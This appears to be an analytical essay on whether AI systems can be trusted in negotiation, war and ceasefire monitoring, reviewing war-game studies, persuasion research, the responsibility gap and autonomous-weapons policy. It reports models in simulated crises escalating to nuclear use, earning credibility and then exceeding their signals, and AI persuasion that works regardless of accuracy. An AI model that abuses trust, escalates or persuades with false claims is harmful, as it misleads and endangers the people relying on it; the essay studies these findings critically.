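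The fixed choices may have made the models look less cooperative than they are. When asked whether to join an arms control agreement, two of the models declined about 70 per cent of the time. Jensen and colleagues then repeated a few of these questions with "none of the above" as an added option. The models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. This matters for peacemaking because most agreements consist of conditional cooperation.

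Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used a longer game in which three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none ever did.

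GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It almost never recommended using nuclear weapons when Jensen and colleagues asked it a single question, yet it used them in every one of Payne's games that had a deadline. Repeated turns explain a small part of the difference. A leader with a 1 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on any turn has about an 18 per cent chance of doing so at some point in twenty turns, but the games with deadlines lasted only eleven turns on average. The deadline probably mattered more, since in games without one GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every time it faced another model.

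The rules may also explain why no model conceded. Each game ended with a winner, decided partly by territory, so a model that gave up territory reduced its chances of winning. Some scenarios also included a warning to a leader that the opportunity might never come again. No people played the same crises, so it is hard to know whether they would have been more conciliatory.

Payne's study is one of the few that tested whether models could earn trust, and it found them good at earning it and willing to abuse it. When the stakes were low, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had signalled 84 per cent of the time, and its opponents often rated it highly credible. At higher levels of conflict, it usually went further than it had signalled. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for eighteen turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the nineteenth. Kant's merchant might treat a traveller who will never return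 in the same way. A record of keeping small promises is weak evidence that an agent will keep a large one if it has more to gain by breaking it.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students at American universities. The models were given the same briefings and options the students had used in four crisis simulations, on subjects such as Taiwan and Greenland. They chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. Each decision offered three to six options, so someone picking at random would have done about as well. The models' explanations focused on stability and cooperation even as their actions became more severe. The students also escalated, though only moderately, and nobody knows whether their choices were wise. The comparison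 is still a reason to be cautious about using a model to stand in for the other side when rehearsing a negotiation.

Earlier experiments raised similar concerns. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested in 2024 tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still change course suddenly. These studies mostly test how models understand a crisis and propose a response. A delegation could partly protect itself by asking the same question many times and checking whether the answer stays the same, as Jensen and colleagues did.

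### What humanitarian negotiators asked for

An aid worker negotiating a convoy through a checkpoint often has no weapon, no money to offer and no law that the men there respect. In *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024) worked with 32 experienced negotiators of this kind to find out what they wanted from AI. They interviewed 14 about their work, then had 15 compare ChatGPT with a tool the researchers had designed.

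The negotiators wanted a machine to summarise long documents, set out what each party wanted and needed, and suggest alternatives along with their risks, but not to tell them what to do. One said, "I just don't want to let my brain be single minded." As part of their analysis, they already list the facts and norms that both sides accept, which provides a starting point even when the sides disagree about everything else. A language model can draft such a list from a hundred pages of notes, and the negotiator can cross out what is wrong.

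Ma and colleagues were surprised at how calmly the negotiators took ChatGPT's mistakes. Negotiators are used to unreliable information and already check it with colleagues, so an invented detail from ChatGPT was one more thing to check. Checking works less well for beginners, who may not know which details look odd. The negotiators also worried about confidentiality and overconfident answers, and they didn't expect such tools to become essential to their work.

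The study shows what a small group of volunteers wanted in 2024, not what machines can do. A negotiator might turn down recommendations that would have helped her. But she has a good reason to want the analysis without the advice. She has to explain her choice to the man at the checkpoint and change it when he objects, which she can do only if she knows why she made it. Hills would recognise this as the difference between knowing what to do and understanding why.

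In *Re-Programming Peace*, a review from Harvard's Belfer Center, Mathen and Sharma (2025) expect AI to help mediators analyse grievances and include more people in a peace process. They also warn that powerful parties may use it for their own ends. If only one delegation at the river can afford a good model, the other will have reason to suspect every clause the model was used on, even the fair ones. The delegation with the model may then understand more, but the two sides may trust each other less.

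### Persuasion without trust

AI systems now clearly outperform people in at least one part of negotiating, which is persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in typed conversations about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had weeks of notice and could win up to £1,000. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

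In another experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, compared with a conversation about something unrelated.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The truth of its claims didn't seem to matter much. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and how much people thought their partner had made up was almost unrelated to how much it had got wrong.

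That last finding is why persuasion should be kept apart from trust. Persuasion changes what someone thinks or does, while trust means relying on someone who could let you down. Suppose a colonel spends an hour with a language model and comes to agree that both armies should pull back five kilometres. He may still refuse to give the order because he doesn't believe the other army will move. More arguments for the withdrawal won't help him, because he needs a reason to rely on the other army or on whoever will be watching it.

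Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this kind of reliance. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine, everyone was talking to a stranger, and the most anyone could lose was a pound. The researchers say the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust, and good mediators spend years trying to earn that trust. If a delegation later finds that a persuasive machine made false claims, it will hold the machine's skill against it.

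The effects also faded. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A ceasefire has to last long after the talks end, so the parties will need some reason to keep it besides having once found the argument convincing.

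### Who keeps the promise

The simplest test of a promise to keep the peace is whether an agent holds back when it could strike first. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. Fearon's gunslingers are in much the same position. When the models could talk, both attacked at once less often, and one-sided attacks made up a larger share of the wars that still occurred. Talking may have made one model more likely to hold back, leaving it open to attack. Adding a third player raised the chance of war by 16 percentage points. The models could make promises, but the only penalty for breaking one was the loss of future rounds.

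AI systems have already negotiated binding agreements outside the laboratory. Walmart uses software from Pactum to bargain with suppliers, and Ma and colleagues report that it reached agreements with 64 per cent of them, against a target of 20 per cent. In 2023 the British company Luminance showed its software negotiating a confidentiality agreement with another copy of itself, and people only had to sign it. These cases go further than any of the peace experiments because the terms were real and the other side could enforce them. But a supplier who doesn't get paid will sue Walmart, because the software proposes terms and sometimes persuades the other side, while the company is bound by the agreement and has money and a reputation to lose.

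Governments could use machines in the same way, and the other side would then be trusting the government, as it does when an ambassador signs. A harder problem arises if a government also hands over later decisions, including whether to keep the agreement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* considers two states that sign an arms control treaty while each relies on its own model for advice. Neither can verify that the other's model will not recommend a catastrophic escalation. Each state would then have less reason to rely on the other's signature, even if both presidents signed sincerely.

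No published trial appears to have made a machine an answerable party to a real settlement. To be answerable, the machine would need to have something that the other side could take if it broke its word. An experimenter could start by giving a software agent its own bank account, letting its partner claim the money if the agent breaks a promise, and observing what the agent does when breaking the promise would earn it more than the account holds.

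## Which moral decisions may be handed to machines

Someone who doubts that machines understand anything can still let them make many decisions. A smoke alarm doesn't understand what a fire is, but a hotel that replaced its alarms with a watchman would be less safe. Understanding also doesn't always make someone the right person to decide. A judge may understand every moral consideration in a case and still have to step aside because the defendant is her brother.

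So even if the delegations at the river agreed about whether a machine is a moral agent, they would still have to decide what to let it do. That depends on whether it will do the job well, who will answer for it if it doesn't, and whether the job ought to belong to somebody in particular. The answer to any one of these questions may be reason enough to refuse, even if the others raise no difficulty.

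### Failing in new cases

Véliz and other critics expect a machine with no grasp of moral reasons to fail in unfamiliar cases. The usual reply is to compare the machine's errors with those of whoever would otherwise do the job. People make many mistakes in war. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published remarks made to a gathering of Nobel laureates by a former American servicemember who operated Tomahawk missiles and the Aegis missile-defence system at 26. The speaker said that service members are "sometimes tired, scared, angry" and that current military processes are flawed. But the remarks don't include the error rates that the comparison requires.

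Suppose people along the river hear 1,000 loud bangs in a week, of which 50 are shells. Observers on foot recognise 40 of the shells and mistake 48 other bangs for shells. A network of microphones detects 49 of the shells and misclassifies 19 other bangs. The network misses fewer shells and raises fewer false alarms, so it would be perverse to reject it because it has no understanding of what a shell does to a house.

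Now suppose that 17 of the network's 19 false reports come from a quarry on the east bank, because its training data included no quarry blasts. The same people would be falsely accused of shelling again and again, which could easily end the ceasefire, whereas the observers' mistakes were scattered along both banks. The overall error rate doesn't show this difference, so testers also need to know where mistakes happen and who suffers from them. If forty monitoring posts run the same program, all forty will also misclassify the same sort of blast, while forty observers might disagree about it.

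A critic can reply that the objection concerns cases nobody has measured yet. The worry is reasonable, since irrelevant details have misled some language models that did well on tidy moral stories. Testers can partly address it by keeping unusual cases, such as recordings from another war, out of the training data and then testing the network on them. A new weapon might confuse the observers too, so someone should check a report from either source before anyone acts on it. Checking matters more if one of the armies wants to fool the network, since that army can look for a sound the network mistakes for shelling and make it on purpose.

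Errors can be compared only where there is a right answer to check against. A patrol can find out whether a bang was a shell by looking for a crater, but no such check can show whether a week without fuel is a fair penalty for firing one. People would have to agree on the right penalties before they could count a machine's mistakes about them, and reaching that agreement is most of the task they hoped to give the machine.

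### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the name "responsibility gap" to cases in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held to account. Robert Sparrow, who would later argue that machines cannot be moral at all, applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have already surrendered. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has reasons for what it does, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too costly. We would charge a human pilot with a war crime, but here Sparrow finds nobody to charge:

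- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they can't predict everything a system that learns will do.
- The commander sent the aircraft out but didn't choose the target. The more the aircraft decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame her.
- The aircraft can't be responsible unless we can punish it, and it is hard to see what would count as punishing it.

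Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons, because fighting justly requires that someone be responsible for the deaths. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own choices for a commander to control them fully but are too young to bear full responsibility. The comparison also suggests how someone could be responsible for what the weapons do. We blame the adults who send children into battle, usually even when they couldn't have foreseen which village the children would burn.

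In reply to Sparrow, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could agree beforehand to answer for whatever the weapon does. Something similar already happens in civil law, where an employer often has to pay for an accident her delivery driver causes, even if she hired him carefully.

This works well for compensation but less well for blame, because agreeing to take the blame for something doesn't make it your fault. If a general signs for the aircraft after years of good tests and it then bombs the prisoners, punishing her looks like punishing a volunteer scapegoat. But signing gives her a strong reason to demand those tests, and to refuse the aircraft if the results are poor. If she signs without reading the results, she has done something wrong and we can fairly blame her for it.

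That leaves the case in which everybody was careful and the aircraft bombed the prisoners anyway. One could call this an accident, like the collapse of a sound bridge in a freak earthquake, which kills people without leaving a gap in responsibility. Sparrow would answer that the earthquake didn't choose its victims. The strength of this reply depends on whether the aircraft really chose, the way a pilot does. If it only followed patterns that nobody had understood well enough, the case looks more like the bridge, and the people who put the aircraft in the air without understanding it were probably less careful than we assumed.

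### When moral agency is not enough

Semler has argued that a robot could be a moral agent without feeling anything, but she is wary of letting such a robot make moral decisions. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) supposes that developers have built such agents and considers a view she calls Indifference, on which there is never any reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one as the decision-maker.

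If two human doctors are equal in every medically relevant way, it seems we should not mind which of them makes the moral decisions their work involves. If we would mind when one of the two is a machine, we seem to be guilty of speciesism, which means favouring a human being just because she is human. Cases like this make it tempting to be indifferent about whether a human or a machine decides.

Semler rejects Indifference, arguing that some decisions call for more than moral agency. She does not claim that people decide better than machines. Because machines lack consciousness, she argues, they can't be harmed or wronged as people can, and they don't feel emotions, though they may have states that play a similar role or produce similar behaviour. She thinks these differences matter in decisions involving relationships and some forms of responsibility.

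We can test this by comparing two human doctors who make equally good decisions, one of whom feels nothing for her patients. Hardly anyone would object to her deciding whether to take out an appendix. But a mother deciding with a doctor whether to stop her son's treatment may well want the one who can share some of her grief. Her preference can't be speciesism, since both doctors are human. This supports Semler, although another mother might prefer the colder doctor because that doctor will stay calm.

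A machine's inability to be harmed is a drawback only where sharing the risk is part of the job. Jurors may judge better partly because they could one day be on trial themselves, and soldiers think better of an officer who shares the danger she sends them into. But we often want a decision made by someone with nothing at stake, which is why a judge can't hear her own brother's case.

Preferring a human decider can also lead to deaths. Suppose a hundred wounded people are waiting for the ferry, and a panel of doctors would put ten of them in the wrong place in the queue, while a machine would misplace only two. The people whom only the panel would misplace have an excellent reason to prefer the machine, and it is hard to see how the doctors' feelings would help them. Deciding whether to pardon a man who had shelled the town would be different. His victims may want that decision made by people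 who understand what he did, and a machine's slightly better record wouldn't make up for the absence of such people.

Semler goes further and argues that we have grounds for *requiring* that people make certain decisions. That seems right for the pardon but wrong for the queue. The differences she relies on would shrink or disappear if a machine became conscious, so her argument gives no reason to prefer humans simply because they are human. If we couldn't tell whether a machine was conscious, we also wouldn't know how far those differences applied.

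### What human control requires

A common compromise, often called a human in the loop, is to let the machine propose and have a person approve. Campaigners and governments usually ask for "meaningful human control", which the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined more exactly in 2018, using two conditions. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) applies both conditions to software that helps people negotiate.

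- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts change, its behaviour changes too.
- Tracing: what the system does can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible for it.

A system can meet either condition without the other. The sapper who lays a landmine knows what it does and may be ready to answer for it, but the mine goes off under a soldier and a child alike, so it doesn't track any reason for sparing the child. A monitoring system that rewrote its own rules might respond very well to people's reasons, but after a few months nobody might understand it. Jonker and colleagues warn about this and conclude that such a system shouldn't adapt itself unless people are at least aware of the changes.

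Having a person press a button each time is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet either condition. A more serious difficulty is deciding *whose* reasons the system should track. The two armies' reasons conflict, and even one delegation may not know what it thinks is fair. Jonker and colleagues discuss a person who wants a software agent to help her negotiate fairly, and distinguish three principles she might have in mind. Suppose two river towns are sharing 60 tonnes of flour. The east town supplied two thirds of the lorries, but the west town has two thirds of the hungry people.

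| Principle | East town | West town |
|---|---|---|
| Equity: in proportion to what each put in | 40 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Equality: the same for each | 30 tonnes | 30 tonnes |
| Need: in proportion to hunger | 20 tonnes | 40 tonnes |

The software can instantly work out all three divisions and show the negotiator which one her offer is closest to, which she may not have noticed. Under their proposal, she and the software examine such questions together, she gives final approval to any change in how the system works, and the system records the reasoning. They acknowledge that this is hard to do, because nobody can follow a program that checks thousands of records a second, and a person whose judgement is rarely needed may stop paying attention.

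CSET's speaker makes the same point more bluntly about weapons, denying that a human in an AI system is automatically a failsafe. Having a person there may tell us whom to blame, but that is accountability only in a "thin sense" if nobody prepared her for the job. Preparing her takes training, certification, regular exercises and engineers who work alongside military units. A state that won't pay for these has already delegated the decision to the machine, whatever its written policy.

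Officers need time as well as training. An officer who has to approve 200 targets in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each. The speaker contrasts a system that answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether an attack would be lawful with one that finds evidence for the officer to consider. The second may speed up the search without shortening the time she has to think. The speaker also imagines adding ten or more models to a group of planners, each designed to challenge the planners' assumptions, because a single model that sounds confident and objective could dominate the discussion. This seems a good idea, though ten models with similar training might all miss the same thing.

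### Drawing the line at killing

Pope Leo XIV considered the question in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal teaching letter) released in May 2026. *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026), a summary by the American Catholic bishops, quotes his main reason: moral judgement involves "conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person", so nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. According to The Dialog, he also dismisses the idea of artificial moral agents that would take over human moral judgement. Semler thinks such agents are possible, but she agrees with him that some decisions must stay with people.

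Leo's practical demands concern answerability more than the nature of conscience. He wants a chain of responsibility that covers those who design, train, authorise and use a system, and investigators who can reconstruct its decisions, so that people can't shift the blame onto "the machine". These demands resemble the tracing condition. He also wants enough time for irreversible decisions, protection for civilians, and an international framework to restrain the arms race.

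Leo's claim about recognising the other as a person is harder to assess. An artillery officer who fires at a grid reference twenty kilometres away may never think about who is there, and people have fought wars like that for more than a century. Leo could reply that officers are able to think about it, and that some do and refuse to fire. That is a real difference from a machine without a conscience. But the reply is also a claim about how often people hold back, and only evidence could show whether a machine with strict limits would kill fewer people than the officers it replaced.

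The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, gives several reasons that don't all depend on conscience. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds, quoted in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), says that letting an algorithm decide who lives and dies crosses a moral red line and is not "something that you can fix with better technology". She adds that the commander remains legally accountable, since nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. If so, the law assigns responsibility in advance, and Sparrow's gap is about whether that is fair to the commander.

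The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles could therefore remain legal. The ban on unpredictable weapons would matter less as the technology improved, but the ban on targeting people would apply however accurate the weapons were.

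Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit in training and humanitarian worker, defends the red line in a guest post for the ICRC's blog. He argues that when an autonomous weapon kills, nobody holds that death in conscience and chooses it. The same is true of landmines, which many countries have banned. He also compares autonomous weapons to poison, which he says the law prohibited because its users can't predict or contain whom it kills. That comparison supports a ban on unpredictable weapons better than it supports his own view that even an accurate machine should never choose to kill someone. His other precedent, the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, is more useful because it shows that states can ban a weapon before its use spreads, without waiting for a catastrophe.

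In November 2026, the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Farge (2026) reports for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The United States suggested spending five years on optional guidelines, according to KPBS, and some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate".

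After a week of talks, states agreed that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an instrument and would recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity, and pointed out that 163 states at the UN General Assembly had called for negotiations the month before. Three days after the talks ended, the ICRC's president told the Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

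Some observers think states should consider leaving the consensus process. The countries that banned anti-personnel mines did this in 1997 and got a strong treaty fairly quickly, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also be strong and fairly quick to negotiate but lack the major powers. It would still put some pressure on countries outside it, though perhaps not much on those with the most to gain from such weapons.

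### Better weapons or fewer wars

Craig Albert, who teaches intelligence and security studies at Augusta University, felt torn when he read the encyclical. In *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) agrees with Pope Leo about human dignity but argues that democracies may have to be ready to use AI in war to protect it. He wants them to keep developing military AI, with much stronger guardrails. He also disputes Leo's claim that just war theory, which sets conditions for when a war can be justified, is "outdated". Albert doesn't think the theory is obsolete just because people now have better tools for settling conflicts, such as diplomacy.

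Elke Schwarz, who writes about the ethics of military technology, is suspicious of the word "responsible" in this sort of argument. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), she argues that responsibility is a relation between people. The word comes from the Latin for pledging something in return, and she takes it to mean answering to the people one's actions affect, as human beings and not as data points. Most work on "responsible AI" instead tries to make systems comply with the law. She thinks this is important but may strip responsibility of its ethical content. She would rather ask whether what we do now is likely to lead to a more violent future.

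Schwarz's question is a good one to put to Albert. Suppose that guardrails halve the number of civilians who die in each strike, but that cheap and accurate weapons make governments strike three times as often. Total civilian deaths would rise by 50 per cent, even though each strike would kill fewer. Keeping people in charge doesn't prevent this. The UN attributes 80 per cent of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones, KPBS reports, and for now people still operate them.

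But a country can't settle Schwarz's question alone, because its enemies also affect how violent the future will be. If it gives up a defensive system and its neighbour attacks as a result, its restraint has made things worse. The origin of a word also doesn't show that filling in compliance forms is empty. A family under the flight path would gain something from a weapon that reliably obeyed the law, even if its makers had never thought about them as persons. Albert's case is reasonable for defensive systems that a country needs and can test. For weapons that mainly make it easier to attack, he would need to show that the guardrails do more good than the extra attacks do harm.

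### Monitoring a ceasefire

Monitoring a ceasefire rarely involves a decision to kill, so the red line gives little guidance about it. Suppose something explodes on the east bank at 2.14 on a Sunday morning, three weeks into the ceasefire. A system of microphones, cameras and drones could do four jobs, each of which raises different difficulties.

Identifying an explosion as a shell, a mine or a gas bottle is the easiest job to hand over. A patrol can check a sample of the system's answers at the site and compare its error rate with that of human observers. The head of the monitoring mission can publish the reports under her own name and take responsibility for them. Nobody on either bank has a special right to say what exploded, so Semler's reasons for preferring a person hardly apply.

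How people use the report matters more than who wrote it. If an alarm automatically allows the east army to fire back, the microphones in effect determine whether the war resumes, and an error that would otherwise require only an apology from the mission could kill hundreds of people. Leo's remark about irreversible decisions is relevant here, even though nobody has asked the system to kill anyone.

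The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe ran a monitoring mission in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022. The mission published counts of explosions, often with a direction, but generally didn't say which side was to blame. It had good reason to be cautious, because the angle of a crater can show that a shell came from the west bank without showing whether it was fired by the west army, a militia that never signed the agreement, or someone who wanted the west army to take the blame. The errors of a system that assigns blame are also harder to measure, because the guilty side seldom confesses. Even a system that named the right army nine times out of ten would make four false accusations in a month with forty shells.

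An accused army is entitled to see the evidence and dispute it. A system that reports only "west army, 90 per cent" gives it no evidence to dispute. The kind of system that CSET's speaker prefers would be better, because it would find the radar track, the photographs of the crater and last week's reports of a militia in those woods. A commission with officers from both armies could then decide. Part of its decision would in any case be a moral judgement, such as whether the west army's commander had done enough to control his men.

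**Choosing a sanction.** Suppose the commission blames the west army, and the agreement allows the commission to suspend fuel deliveries to the west bank. There is no record of correct sanctions to test a machine against. The parties could avoid the problem by writing a schedule of penalties into the agreement, say one week without fuel for each shell. The machine would then only apply a penalty that people had chosen, and those people would remain answerable for the choice.

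When the west bank's hospital needs that week's fuel for its generator, somebody has to be able to make an exception to the schedule. Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, found that people feared losing this flexibility. In their workshops, 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States discussed the use of AI in decisions such as diagnosing strokes and screening job applicants. The participants expected AI to handle mechanical tasks well but to apply rigid criteria, and thought it largely incapable of morally complex judgements. The researchers call the possibility of going beyond the formal criteria and working around the system "negotiability".

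The participants' view of what machines can do is out of date, because the workshops took place in 2019 and a modern language model can recognise that a hospital is a special case. Even if a machine can make exceptions, the doctor at the hospital may still want to plead with a person who has the authority to change the decision and will have to face her if he refuses. The system could calculate how many hours the generator has left and warn the commission before the penalty begins, and the commissioners should then decide.

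On reliability alone, the decision to resume talks might be easier to delegate than the sanction. Talks can be broken off again if they were a mistake, but the death of a patient when the generator stops cannot be reversed. A system trained on data from many ceasefires might also be better than a tired minister at judging when talks are likely to succeed, though there have been too few comparable wars to test this well.

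Automating the decision can even help. If talks resume automatically under the agreement after ten days without shelling, neither president has to look weak by asking for them, and a machine can count the days. But the presidents chose that rule when they signed, so the machine isn't really deciding. That would change if the system could order both delegations to resume talks whenever it judged the time was right.

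The objection to that would largely hold even if the machine made no mistakes. When the east's president agrees to meet the people whose side may have fired on Sunday, she takes a political risk, which shows the west something about how much she wants peace, but only if a machine didn't send her. She also has to explain her decision to the families of anyone who died on Sunday. She can tell them that the forecast was good, and it may even have persuaded her, but they will want to know why she thought it was worth going back.
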